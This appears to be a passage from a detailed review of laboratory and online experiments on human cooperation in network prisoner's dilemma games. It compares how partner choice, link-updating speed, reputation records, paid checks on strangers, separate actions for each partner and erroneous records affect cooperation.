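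Very fast updating hurt cooperation in one experiment but not in another, most plausibly because only the second required consent for new links. If cooperators can refuse links with defectors, faster updating lets them drop defectors sooner without letting those defectors link to them again. In the modified game of Wang and colleagues, players who could make 23 changes after every round, enough to reconsider every other person in the group, cooperated about as much as players who could make five. Shirado and colleagues expected that requiring consent would probably have changed their result. Gallo and colleagues required consent and found that speed had only a weak effect and that faster updating did no harm, which also fits this explanation.

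Free choice of partners may explain why slow updating was enough to raise cooperation in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In the slow groups of the 2011 experiment, each player made about one linking decision per round, but always about a randomly chosen person. Some players in the experiment by Wang and colleagues could make only one change every three rounds, but they could choose whom it involved. In the 2018 experiment by Harrell and colleagues, players could also choose whom to drop every third round, and cooperation was far higher than on a fixed network.

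But both of these experiments also required consent, so free choice of partners may not be the only reason slow updating can work. Gallo and colleagues kept the consent rule but paired players at random. If free choice were the main reason, speed should have mattered a lot in their experiment, and it did not. However, their groups of 12 started fully linked, so players didn't need to search for partners at the start.

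The modified game shows that payoffs affect how high cooperation gets and how long it lasts. They explain less well why the studies disagree about the effect of letting links change more often. Wang and colleagues found diminishing returns from more frequent changes with both sets of payoffs, and Shirado and colleagues found their peak in cooperation with the same payoffs that Rand and colleagues had used.

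None of these differences explains why, at a rate of 30%, cooperation held in the 2011 experiment but declined in the 2013 one. Both experiments used the same payoffs and rules for changing links, and recruited participants from the same website. The most obvious remaining difference is length, as the 2011 games had an expected length of five rounds and the 2013 games all lasted 15. A slow decline would have been easy to miss in the shorter games. The conflicting results could also be due to chance, because each condition had only about ten groups. Either way, the evidence for a threshold between 10 and 30% is weak, because it comes from only two rates and the closest replication did not find stable cooperation at 30%.

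The experiments also differed in how much players could learn about others' past actions. Wang and colleagues let players look up five past actions of anyone in the group before proposing a link. Shirado and colleagues showed players one action by a person the computer had selected, and Bednarik and colleagues showed them nothing about a stranger's past. Infrequent link changes may be enough to support cooperation only when players can use them to link to people they already know to be cooperative.

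## Experiments on how much players see of each other's past

Several experimenters have tested how much records matter by varying what players could see of how neighbours, strangers or both had behaved, while keeping the rules for changing links the same.

### Hiding everyone's actions

In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015), Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players the last 0, 1, 3 or 5 actions of everyone in their group. The 243 participants, from a university in Madrid, played in groups of 17 to 25. Each started with four neighbours and played 25 rounds without knowing the number in advance. After each round, players could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones, which the other player could refuse. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 10, 7, 0 and 0, so a link to a defector was worth the same as no link.

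In the condition with no record, players learned how many of their neighbours had cooperated, but not which ones.

| Past actions shown | Average cooperation | Share of possible links at the end | Links broken per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 85% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 49% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 58% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 61% | 0.8 |

When players saw no record of each other's past choices, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20% over the game. With a record of any length, it stayed at roughly 50 to 60%. Players who cannot tell their neighbours apart can only cut links at random, so they are as likely to drop a cooperator as a defector. Partner choice then gives players no reason to cooperate and does not group cooperators together. Players without a record ended up linked to nearly everyone, which made sense because no link could lower their payoff.

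Cooperation doubled when players could see one of each other's past actions instead of none. The same five groups played under both conditions, in varying order, so differences between people cannot explain the increase. The benefit of showing three actions instead of one is less certain. Six other groups, recruited months later, played with three and five actions, so the gap of 9 percentage points between one action and three might reflect who took part. Cooperation did not differ significantly between three actions and five.

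Hiding all actions prevented players from identifying defectors among both neighbours and strangers. The experiment therefore shows that partner choice needs some record of past actions, but it does not show that players need to see everyone's record.

Even when players could see five past actions, they cooperated much less than players in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which had a similar record and similar rules for changing links. Cuesta and colleagues attribute the gap to the payoffs. Their players lost nothing by staying linked to a defector, whereas cooperators in Wang and colleagues' game lost points. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that cooperation was higher when cooperators lost more points from links to defectors, although the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how much practice the players had.

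### How players judged a record

Cuesta and colleagues also worked out how players judged each other from a list of past actions. For each possible record, they calculated how often players accepted a link proposal from someone who had it. Acceptance rates were about the same for records with the same number of cooperative actions and the same latest action. The order of the earlier actions made no detectable difference.

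They therefore gave each player a reputation score,

r = w × (latest action) + (1 − w) × (share of cooperative actions in the record),

where the latest action counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. They assumed that the acceptance rate rises in a straight line with r, and fitted the line to the data. The fit gives one coefficient for the latest action and another for the share of cooperative actions, and w is the first divided by the sum of the two. It came to 0.28 when players saw three actions and 0.165 when they saw five. (The paper's methods section attaches w to the other term, but its main results, and the later *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020), treat it as the weight on the latest action.)

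One comparison gives nearly the same estimate of w, the weight on the latest action, without a fitted line. When players could see five past actions, they accepted proposals equally often from someone who had cooperated three times but defected in the latest round and from someone who had cooperated twice, including the latest round. If the two have equal scores, then (1 − w) × 3/5 = (1 − w) × 2/5 + w, which gives w = 1/6.

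The latest action counted about twice as much as any earlier one whether three or five actions were visible, so the drop in w from 0.28 to 0.165 does not mean that players with longer records cared less about recent behaviour. The latest action also counts towards the share of cooperative actions, so with five visible actions its full weight is w + (1 − w)/5, or about 0.33, and each earlier action has a weight of about 0.17. With three actions, the weights are 0.52 and 0.24.

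These weights show what a single defection costs a player who otherwise always cooperates and would have a score of 1.

| Past actions shown | Score just after the defection | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.76 for two rounds, then 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 for four rounds, then 1 |

The loss adds up to 1 over the rounds in every case. A longer record spreads the penalty over more rounds without making it larger, which may be why players cooperated no more when they saw five actions than when they saw three. A one-action record makes the immediate penalty severe, and players who saw only one action broke nearly twice as many links as those who saw three or five.

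Most players kept a good but imperfect record. When three of their actions were visible, typically two were cooperative, and when five were visible, between two and four were. Hardly anyone cooperated more than ten times in a row. Players seem to have cooperated enough to remain acceptable as partners and defected when doing so would not jeopardize that.

Cuesta and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could improve trust by showing a seller's latest transaction next to the average rating. Their data show that people use the latest action when they can see it. But every group that was shown a record saw the latest action, so the experiment does not test whether adding it to an average would raise cooperation.

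### Neighbours only, or everyone

*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (Gallo and Yan, 2015) compared local and global records directly. Its 364 participants, recruited online, played in 28 groups of 13. Players in every group saw their neighbours' last five actions, and in half of the groups they saw everyone else's too. Within each half, seven groups could also see a map of who was linked to whom, which gave four treatments of seven groups each.

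Yan (2014) first reported the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation*, which gives the rules in detail. The game began with no links and lasted 13 to 16 rounds. In each round, players first cut or proposed as many links as they liked, then accepted or refused proposals, and finally chose one action for all their neighbours. T, R, P and S were 5, 3, −3 and −5, so two linked defectors each lost 3 points.

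Cooperation was almost twice as high with global records as with local ones, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015). Yan defines the level of cooperation as the share of all 78 possible pairs in a group of 13 who are linked and both cooperate, so it can double without twice as many people cooperating. Eight cooperators who are all linked to one another make up 28 such pairs, or 36%, while eleven make up 55, or 71%. The level can also double if cooperators form more links.

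Both probably contributed, since networks were denser and more players cooperated when records were global. When players saw everyone's record and the map, the share of cooperators was significantly higher than in either treatment with local records. When they saw everyone's record without the map, the share was higher than with local records and the map (p = 0.047), but the difference from local records without the map fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). With only seven groups per treatment, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the share was higher with global records in every comparison.

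The payoffs help explain why strangers' records mattered. Suppose a player knows only that a stranger will cooperate with probability p. A one-round link then earns a cooperator 3p − 5(1 − p) on average and a defector 5p − 3(1 − p). The cooperator gains only if p is above 5/8, while the defector gains if p is above 3/8. When strangers' records are hidden, cooperators therefore have more reason than defectors to avoid strangers, and a stranger who proposes a link is more likely to be a defector. Players can cut a bad link in the next round, which makes trying a stranger less risky than this calculation implies, but a global record removes most of the risk at once.

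When records were hidden, players in the experiment by Cuesta and colleagues formed more links, connecting to almost everyone, because they lost nothing by linking to a defector. Gallo and Yan's players formed fewer links when strangers' records were hidden, because linking to a defector could lower their payoff.

### A separate community of cooperators

Showing players the map did not change the total amount of cooperation. Yan's thesis describes the map as enhancing cooperation when players also have global records, partly because groups with both differed more clearly from groups with local records. However, the thesis reports no significant difference in cooperation between groups that had global records with the map and groups that had them without it. The abstract of the published paper states that the map had no effect on total cooperation and changed only how it was distributed.

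To study this distribution, Yan used a standard algorithm that divides a network into communities. It starts with each player in a separate community, then merges communities or moves players as long as this leaves more links inside communities than chance would produce. In every treatment, the algorithm most often found two communities, and the two largest together contained over 85% of the players. The algorithm can divide almost any network, so finding two communities is not evidence that cooperators had separated from defectors unless the communities also behaved differently.

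They did so only when players had both global records and the map. In those groups, the largest community averaged eight players and was significantly more cooperative than the second, which averaged about five. Members of the largest community cut more links, while members of the second lost more links and had more of their proposals refused. With global records alone, the largest community was just as big, but it was not significantly more cooperative than the second, and its members were no more likely to cut links or refuse proposals.

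A record shows that a player has cooperated, but not whether that player's other partners also cooperate. The map shows this, so it can help cooperators find the part of the network where other cooperators have gathered. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately, and the thesis compares many features of the communities with only seven groups per treatment.

Separation benefited players in the cooperative community, where each interaction was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community, according to the Cambridge announcement. Gallo says in the announcement that the defectors arguably brought their exclusion on themselves, but that the same pattern might be undesirable if people sorted one another by a neutral trait such as accent.

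### Paying to check a stranger

Outside the laboratory, records of people's past behaviour often exist but take money or effort to obtain. In their 2014 experiment, Antonioni and colleagues charged players 0, 4 or 8 points to see the latest action of each possible new partner. Dropping a neighbour who had just defected was always free. The price therefore affected only what players knew about strangers, so the experiment tests the effect of strangers' records more directly than one that hides everyone's actions.

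Slightly under half of the players cooperated at the start in all three conditions. The table shows where they ended after 15 rounds.

| Price of a check | Cooperation in the last round | Possible partners checked by cooperators | Neighbours per player at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 80% | 95% | about 6 |
| 4 | about 55% | just under 80% | about 5 |
| 8 | about 35% | about 60% | under 4 |

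When checking a stranger's past was free, cooperators almost never linked to a known defector, and most of a defector's new links were to other defectors. Higher prices led cooperators to check fewer strangers and form more links blindly. When a check cost 8 points, they left about four in ten possible partners unchecked. This made defection more rewarding, because a defector was more likely to meet a cooperator who did not check. Cooperating also became less useful for attracting partners, since fewer of them would notice it. The theory of hidden records predicts the same problem.

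Defectors nearly stopped checking other players' pasts once it cost anything. They had little use for the information, since they gained from a link to a cooperator and lost nothing from a link to another defector.

A cooperator's decision is harder. Suppose a stranger defects with probability d, and a cooperator who links blindly can drop a defector after one round. Compared with linking blindly, a check costs its price but avoids the loss of −S points whenever the stranger turns out to be a defector. It is worthwhile only if

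price < d × (−S).

If a check costs half of the possible loss, for example, checking is worthwhile only when more than half of strangers defect. Cooperators therefore have the least reason to check when most people cooperate, which is also when a defector can gain the most by going unnoticed. Each check also helps the rest of the group by making defection less profitable, but only the player who checks pays for it. Players may therefore check too rarely even if each of them decides sensibly.

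At the middle price of 4 points, some games ended with a clear majority of cooperators, and others with many defectors and a few poorly connected cooperators. Antonioni and colleagues suggest that 4 points is close to a threshold. But only six groups took part, each playing two games at a single price, so there were on average two groups per price. That is too few to locate a threshold or to treat the 55% average as reliable. The contrast between free checks and the highest price is more convincing, because defectors prevailed in every game at 8 points.

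### Records when nobody can choose a partner

A record might raise cooperation even if players cannot change partners, since people who hear about a defection can respond by defecting on the person responsible. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested this idea with 156 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 26 groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, the computer matched every player with two of the other five, and players chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. Players in half of the groups saw only the results of their own games, while those in the other half saw everyone's.

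T, R, P and S were 60, 40, 20 and 0. Suppose players cooperate with each partner until they learn that this partner has defected, and then defect on that partner for good. If players see only their own games, someone who defects on one partner gains 20 points now and loses 20 each time the two meet again. They meet in 40% of rounds, so with a continuation probability δ, the gain and the loss are equal when

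20 = 0.4 × 20 × δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ = 5/7. If everyone sees every game, someone who defects on both partners gains 40 points now but loses 40 in every later round, because all possible partners know. The threshold is then only 1/2. The experiment had a fixed length instead of a continuation probability, so Corten and colleagues used the theory only to predict that cooperation would be higher when players saw everyone's games.

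Letting players see everyone's games did not significantly change cooperation at either university. Cooperation was slightly lower at one and slightly higher at the other, and pooling the data left almost no difference. In the first meeting of each pair, when players should already have been anticipating the effect on their reputation, cooperation was lower with the full record at both universities, though again not significantly.

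Corten and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough because an earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues had found a difference of about 19 percentage points. A rough calculation, using their 13 groups per condition and the spread they report for the later rounds, gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The data count against an effect as large as the earlier one, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 5 points. The earlier result is also uncertain, since Rapoport and colleagues reported no significance tests.

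The paper offers several reasons why a full record might not help. Such a record spreads news of defection as well as cooperation. If someone defects by mistake or in retaliation, everyone who sees it may start defecting on that person, whereas without the record only one relationship would suffer. Players may also have struggled to use so much information. Rapoport and colleagues used a simpler design, in which players had one game per round and saw only what their current partner had done to others.

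On a changeable network, players who see a bad record can refuse the link instead of retaliating.

### Being rated and being chosen

*Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016) reports three online studies of the same question without a network. Players received 10 cents and could keep it or give it to a partner, who would receive double. Most games were between strangers who met once.

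In the first study, some players knew that their partner would see what they had done and rate it from one to five stars. They cooperated no more than players without ratings. In the second study, players also learned that the experimenters would use the ratings to pick people for a later, well-paid task. Cooperation again did not differ significantly from the original group without ratings, although the two groups played at different times.

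In the third study, people first played an ordinary game. Before a second game, they learned that someone would rate their action and that another player would then choose a partner for a further game from five people with different ratings. In one version, 20 of the 49 people who had defected in the first game cooperated in the second, and 3 of the 55 cooperators switched to defection, so cooperation rose from 53% to 69%. In another version, where players had chosen their own partner for the first game, 16 of 53 defectors switched to cooperation and no cooperators switched to defection.

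Capraro and colleagues conclude that being rated matters only when it affects whether others will choose you. The results fit this conclusion, but the design does not isolate the effect of being chosen. The third study compares the same people before and after a change in the rules, with no group that played a second game with ratings but without selection, so some people might have switched because they were playing again or had read more instructions. The further game never took place, and Capraro and colleagues note that participants who suspected this would have had less reason to respond, which would make the measured effect too small.

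In the first study, a player's rating depended on who gave it as well as on what the player did. Cooperators gave defectors an average of 1.5 stars, while defectors gave other defectors 2.8. Players cooperated much less with partners who had one star, but no more with those who had five stars than with those who had no rating. These ratings are a less reliable guide to past actions than the accurate records in the other experiments, and Gallo and colleagues found that uncertainty about records reduces cooperation when players can change their links.

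### Do records and partner choice need each other?

Players need some record of each other's past to choose partners, but it is less clear whether knowing only about their own neighbours is enough. The table compares conditions by what players could do with the information they had.

| Condition | Could players drop a neighbour for defecting? | Could they recognise a stranger who had defected? | Cooperation |
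|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues, no record | No | No | Fell to about 20% |
| Gallo and Yan, local records | Yes | No | About half the level with global records |
| Antonioni and colleagues, highest price | Yes | Only by paying | Fell to about 35% |
| Harrell and colleagues, no record of candidates | Yes | No | Reached 92% |
| Antonioni and colleagues, free checks | Yes | Yes | Rose to about 80% |

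The high cooperation rate in Harrell and colleagues' experiment shows that players do not always need to see strangers' records. But their players could choose a separate action for each neighbour, and about 70% cooperated even on the fixed network. Gallo and Yan, and Antonioni and colleagues, made players choose one action for all their neighbours. Recognising defectors before linking to them may be more useful under that rule, because punishing them afterwards is harder.

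In a 2018 comment, Cuesta and colleagues argue that cooperation needs some reputation information to be stable but that the amount makes little difference. Their comparison of records of three and five actions supports this for the length of a record. They also cite Gallo and Yan as agreeing, but Gallo and Yan found a large difference between local and global records, which suggests that whom a record covers can matter a great deal.

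The evidence that records help only when players can choose partners is weaker. Corten and colleagues found no clear benefit from a full record when the computer assigned partners, and Capraro and colleagues found no benefit from ratings until other players could use them to choose partners. But both conclusions depend partly on comparing studies that used different games and kinds of record. A stronger test would vary both records and partner choice in a single experiment. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson did this in 2018, and when players could change their links, cooperation came close to 100% whether or not they could see strangers' records.

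## The experiment that found no effect of reputation

In most earlier experiments, players on a changeable network could see something of a stranger's past before linking to them. Melamed and colleagues objected in 2017 that this design arguably mixed up the effect of reputation with the freedom to change partners. The same three researchers tried to separate the two on a larger scale in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018). They concluded that players use reputations to choose partners, but that cooperation levels are "driven purely by dynamics", meaning the freedom to change links.

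### Design and results

Groups of about 25 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 16 rounds of the 50-and-100 game. Players started with four links on average. Some groups started on a random network, where two neighbours of the same player were linked to each other about 17% of the time. Others started on a clustered network, meant to imitate the close circles in which people often live and work, where the figure was 42%.

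The links then either stayed fixed or could change. When links could change, players first chose an action and could then cut a link. Next they could propose a new link, and then they accepted or refused the proposals they had received. In the last two steps, Melamed and colleagues varied what players learned about others' reputations. Some groups received no such information, and the rest received either "local" or "global" information.

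| Network | How players chose their actions | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One action for all neighbours | Higher when the network was clustered |
| Changeable | One action for all neighbours | Close to 100% after two or three rounds, whatever the information about reputations |
| Fixed | A separate action for each neighbour | As high as on changeable networks |

The starting shape made no difference in networks that players could change, presumably because they soon rebuilt them. Supplementary conditions again showed no effect of reputation on how much people cooperated.

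The paper reports 2,675 participants, and Northwestern University's summary, which has the same title, lists 1,979 of them in 16 conditions. But Ohio State University's press release gives the number of people as 810, some of whom played several games. The larger figures may therefore count places in games rather than people, in which case the average person played about three games. At 25 players per game, 1,979 places would fill about 79 games, or about five per condition.

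Five games are enough to rule out a large effect of reputation when nearly everyone cooperates in all of them. They are weaker evidence about settings where cooperation is harder, because a player's record cannot do much to raise a rate that is already close to 100%. Repeated play could also have made the information conditions look more alike, because someone who had learned to cooperate in a game with reputations may have kept cooperating in a game without them.

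Near-universal cooperation also explains how players could use reputations without cooperating more as a result. When 95% of players cooperate, a link to a random stranger is worth 45 points per round to a cooperator, and a link to a known cooperator is worth 50. When only 65% cooperate, the random link is worth 15. Records should therefore have helped most in the first few rounds, before cooperation peaked, but it peaked just as quickly without them.

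### What "no reputation" left visible

In their 2018 reply, Cuesta and colleagues point out that the condition without reputation hid only the past of possible new partners. Players still knew what each current partner had done in the last round, both when they chose their own action and when they decided whom to cut.

That information is enough for players to leave a defector. Cuesta and colleagues argue that players have every incentive to replace a defector with an unknown person, and that anyone who foresees this has a strong incentive to cooperate. They count the information that makes this possible as reputation, so in their view every condition in the experiment included reputation.

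The two teams disagree more about what "reputation" means than about the facts. In the final report on the grant that funded their work, *The Social Structural Foundations of Reputation, Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior* (University of South Carolina, 2019), Melamed and colleagues describe pure dynamics as including "the severing of ties to noncooperators". Players cannot do this unless they know who failed to cooperate, so what Melamed and colleagues call dynamics already includes the information that Cuesta and colleagues call reputation.

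In ordinary speech, a person's reputation is what others hear about them, not your own experience of how they treated you. The single-action rule blurs this distinction, because what a neighbour did to you is also what that neighbour did to everyone else. Whatever terms are used, the difference between knowing about neighbours and knowing about strangers matters for the argument. The experiment shows that cooperation can reach very high levels when players know nothing about strangers, but it does not show that this can happen when they know nothing about their neighbours either.

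Only the condition without records in the 2015 experiment by Cuesta and colleagues tested the second claim. Cooperation fell in that condition because players could not tell which neighbours had defected. This is unusual outside the laboratory, where a person who lends money or delivers goods normally finds out whether that partner kept their side of the bargain. For most practical purposes, the question is therefore whether people also need to know about strangers.

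### Why did strangers' records matter elsewhere?

The 2018 result conflicts with Gallo and Yan's finding that cooperation was much higher with global records than with local ones. The three experiments differed in several ways that might explain their results.

| | Melamed and colleagues, no reputation | Cuesta and colleagues, no record | Gallo and Yan, local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players saw of each neighbour | Last action | Nothing | Last five actions |
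| What players saw of strangers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| T, R, P, S | 100, 50, 0, −50 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 5, 3, −3, −5 |
| Links at the start | 4 on average | 4 | None |
| New links a player could propose per round | 1 | Up to 5 | Any number |
| Rounds | 16 | 25 | 13 to 16 |
| Cooperation | Close to 100% | Fell to about 20% | About half the level with global records |

The length of the games explains little of the difference between the two experiments' results. Gallo and Yan's games were about as long as those of Melamed and colleagues, in which cooperation peaked within three rounds.

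The information the experimenters hid can explain why cooperation failed in Cuesta and colleagues' condition, but not the conflict with Gallo and Yan, whose players saw more of their neighbours' past than players in the 2018 experiment did.

Different payoffs might explain part of that conflict. A cooperator who links to a stranger for one round gains on average if the stranger has more than a 50% chance of cooperating with the payoffs of Melamed and colleagues, or more than a 62.5% chance with Gallo and Yan's. But a player can drop a stranger who defects and keep one who cooperates. If a link to a cooperator would last three rounds, the required chances fall to 25% and 36%. Linking to strangers was riskier in Gallo and Yan's game, but the difference was modest for players who looked a few rounds ahead.

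The rules for finding new partners probably mattered more, because they determine how quickly a defector can replace the partners who drop them. Suppose a player in the 2018 game starts with four partners, everyone else cooperates, neighbours drop a defector after one round, and strangers accept any proposal. Over 16 rounds, the player's earnings depend on how many partners they can replace at a time.

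| The player's behaviour | Points over 16 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates and keeps the four partners | 3,200 |
| Always defects and finds one new partner per round | 1,900 |
| Always defects and finds four new partners per round | 6,400 |

With one new partner per round, the defector earns 400 points at first and 100 in every later round, and falls behind the cooperator from the fourth round on. Proposals from other players would add to both totals, but the cooperator would keep the partners gained this way. A limit of one proposal per round therefore partly substitutes for a public record, because the defector, though unknown to strangers, can't meet enough of them to make up for the lost partners. Lucier and colleagues rely on the same penalty in their theory.

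Gallo and Yan's players could propose links to everyone at once, so a defector with a hidden past could replace lost partners much faster. Their game also began with no links, so every first partner was a stranger. In the 2018 experiment by Harrell and colleagues, players could propose only one link every three rounds, and cooperation was high even when they could not see strangers' records, as this explanation predicts.

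A 2014 experiment by Antonioni and colleagues is an exception. It also let players seek at most one new partner per round, yet cooperation ended at about 35% when strangers' records were expensive. Players could not drop one neighbour and seek another in the same round, so cooperators may have put off dropping defectors. But the experiment was small, and other differences could also explain its result.

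The data rule out length of play as the reason the 2018 experiment found no effect, and they make it very likely that players need to know which of their neighbours have defected. They cannot separate the effect of payoffs from that of the rules for finding partners, because Gallo and Yan's experiment differed from that of Melamed and colleagues in both. An experiment that kept the payoffs the same and varied only how many links a player could propose, with and without strangers' records, would test this directly. Practice and the ceiling on cooperation also remain possible explanations.

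A later experiment by the same team complicates the claim that only the freedom to change links matters. According to the University of South Carolina report, participants could choose partners by group identity, by reputation for cooperating, or by both. Preferring partners from one's own group raised cooperation beyond the effects of changeable links and reputations, and it made the networks more clustered. Simulations based on the participants' choices were used to study the implications for segregation. Information about strangers can therefore affect cooperation on a changeable network even when it is not a record of their behaviour.

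### A separate action for each partner

The other main finding of the 2018 experiment was that players on a fixed network cooperated as much as players on changeable networks when they could choose a separate action for each neighbour, instead of following the single-action rule. Cuesta and colleagues reject the conclusion about reputation but consider the comparison of the two rules valuable because nobody had tested both in the same setting before.

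Targeted choice can replace changeable links because mutual defection pays the same as no link in the 50-and-100 game. Someone with two cooperative neighbours and one defecting neighbour can defect against only the defector and earn 50 + 50 + 0 = 100 points, the same as if they cut that link. The defector loses the same amount in both cases, and the cooperative neighbours lose nothing.

Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, developed a model of this kind of selective response. Their cooperators live on a fixed network but stop playing for a while with any neighbour who exploits them. From time to time they test whether that neighbour has changed. Players reconsider their strategy only occasionally, and when they do, they predict what cooperating and defecting would earn them in later rounds. If they look ahead indefinitely, a cooperator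 with k neighbours, of whom k_C cooperate, goes on cooperating when

b/c > 1 + (k/k_C) × x/(1 − x).

Here x is the long-run chance per round that a persistent defector exploits the cooperator. It is roughly the square root of the chance that a player reconsiders their strategy in a given round, because cooperators stay away longer from defectors who rarely change.

If that chance is 4%, x is about 0.18. A cooperator with four neighbours then needs a benefit of about 1.9 times the cost if only one neighbour cooperates, and about 1.2 times if all four do. The 50-and-100 game, with a ratio of 2, meets both conditions. It does not meet the rule for players who copy successful neighbours (b/c > k), which requires a ratio above 4. Cooperation in the model requires considerable foresight, since players who look only one round ahead always defect. But the model shows that players who can respond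 to each neighbour separately may not need new partners to sustain cooperation.

### Fixed networks did not always catch up

An earlier experiment with targeted choice had found clearly more cooperation when players could change partners. In *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), groups of ten students played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 40, 25, 0 and −10 cents. Each player had three partners and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. In half the groups, a player could leave any partner after each round, and both then got a new partner at random from those who were also looking for one.

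The doctoral thesis that contains the paper, Fehl (2011), *Experimental and theoretical investigations of the emergence and sustenance of prosocial behavior*, reports average cooperation of 48% on the fixed network. On the changeable network, an average group had 8.9 pairs in which both players cooperated, 3.2 in which one did and 2.4 in which neither did, which implies that players cooperated about 73% of the time. Cooperation was already higher on the changeable network in the first round (60% against 48%), before anyone had left a partner. Players seem to have cooperated partly because they expected the option to leave to matter.

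Players could recognise the alias of someone they had met before, but they knew nothing about any other new partner. The experiment had therefore already shown that letting players change their links can raise cooperation even when they cannot see strangers' records. It also weakens the objection that earlier work had never separated the effect of changing partners from the effect of reputation.

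Pacheco and colleagues had suggested, based on a model of repeated games on changeable networks, that players who can retaliate may do better to keep a defecting partner, so that the same person does not exploit them again later. Participants were instead more likely to leave a partner who defected. Fehl's thesis gives an estimate that defection multiplied the odds of leaving by about 32. Fehl attributes this to the limit of three partners, since a player who kept a defector gave up the chance of a better partner.

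Dropping links to defectors also grouped cooperative players together. In the groups where links could change, two partners of the same player were more often linked to each other than in simulations where links broke at random, and the most cooperative players were in the most tightly connected clusters. Players couldn't see who their partners' other partners were, so they cannot have planned this. The clusters formed because links between cooperators lasted while others broke.

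| Experiment with targeted choice | Fixed network | Changeable network |
|---|---|---|
| Fehl and colleagues, all rounds | 48% | about 73% |
| Harrell and colleagues, no record of candidates, last three rounds | 70% | 92% |
| Melamed and colleagues | As high as on changeable networks | Close to 100% |

The difference is about 25 percentage points in the first experiment and 22 in the second, so the third is the exception. Payoffs do not explain why. Defecting on a cooperator paid 1.6 times as much as mutual cooperation in the game of Fehl and colleagues and twice as much in that of Melamed and colleagues, so cooperation on a fixed network should have been easier to sustain in the game of Fehl and colleagues. Harrell and colleagues used the same payoffs as Melamed and colleagues, and the same three researchers ran both experiments.

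Differences between the participants may partly explain the different results. The first two experiments used students, and the third used online workers, some of whom played several games. The advantage of changeable links should also vary from group to group. Targeted choice lets players punish a defector as precisely as cutting a link does, but it does not give them anyone better to play with, which matters much more when their neighbours persistently defect than when they are all willing to cooperate. The 2018 result is good evidence that the single-action rule reduces cooperation on fixed networks, but the other two experiments show that changeable links can still help when the rule is removed.

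### Is it still a network?

Antonioni and colleagues object that targeted choice leaves only separate two-person games, and this objection also applies to the 2018 result. If they are right, high cooperation on a fixed network with targeted choice shows only that pairs can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's actions, which experimenters already knew. But if targeted choice is more realistic, as Melamed and colleagues argue, an experiment without it may exaggerate how much people need to change partners.

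The objection is correct about the payoffs, since what a player earns from one partner does not depend on what they do to another, but it is less accurate about behaviour. In another experiment in her thesis, Fehl compared 100 students who each had one fixed partner with 100 who had three and could treat each differently. If students had treated the games as independent, both groups should have cooperated equally, but those with three partners cooperated less overall. They typically built one cooperative relationship and had another that stayed uncooperative. Harrell and colleagues likewise found that the chance to drop some partners made players more cooperative towards partners they could not drop.

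Targeted choice therefore weakens the connections between a player's relationships without removing them. Which rule is appropriate depends on the situation the experiment is meant to represent. A trader can stop supplying one customer who does not pay, but someone who tidies a shared workshop benefits careless colleagues along with considerate ones. A player on a fixed network has to hurt cooperators to punish a defector only in the second case, so the freedom to cut links should make the most difference there.

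## Experiments in which the record is wrong

Researchers disagree about how much of the past players need to see for reputation to work, but the experiments on both sides showed players only accurate records. Outside the laboratory, a record can be wrong by accident, as when a lost parcel makes an honest seller look like a cheat, or because somebody has tampered with it. Theorists usually leave out wrong records too. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025), a recent model of reputation on networks, assumes that the information players pass on is accurate and leaves noisy or distorted records for later work. Two experiments on changeable networks have tested wrong records. One used random errors, and the other let players pay to look better than they were.

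### Actions that go wrong

Gallo and colleagues put 384 students in Singapore into groups of 12, with eight groups in each of four treatments. Everyone started linked to everyone else in their group. Each round from the second on, the computer drew 6 of the 66 pairs (9%) in the slow groups and 33 (50%) in the fast groups. The members of those pairs could cut their link or propose a new one. Players could see the last five actions of everyone in the group and chose one action for all their neighbours. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 5, 3, −3 and −5, as in the experiment by Gallo and Yan.

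In half of the groups, the computer reversed each intended action with a probability of 15%, and the players knew this. A reversed action changed the payoffs of the player and all their neighbours, and the record showed it instead of the action the player had intended. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own action, but never whether a neighbour's defection was deliberate.

| Treatment | Pairs in mutual cooperation | Players who meant to cooperate | Group's points per round |
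|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no errors | 25.5% | about 60% | 56 |
| Slow, errors | 14.4% | about 44% | −20 |
| Fast, no errors | 28.5% | about 68% | 96 |
| Fast, errors | 19.8% | about 56% | 21 |

The first column gives Gallo and colleagues' measure. Like Yan's, it is the share of all possible pairs who are linked and both cooperate, but it counts what players meant to do. It is therefore not comparable with the cooperation rates in most other experiments. The second column gives the more familiar share of players who cooperate, calculated from separate averages for those who cooperated and those who defected in the first round.

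Errors significantly reduced mutual cooperation at both updating speeds. Faster updating raised it slightly, but not significantly, with errors (p = 0.071) or without them (p = 0.345).

The harm from errors built up during play. In the first round, between 55% and 57% of players meant to cooperate in every treatment, so announcing errors did not by itself make people less willing to cooperate. Over the following rounds, the share was higher in the treatments without errors. With errors, it fell in the slow groups and stayed about the same in the fast ones.

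### The same game on a smaller scale

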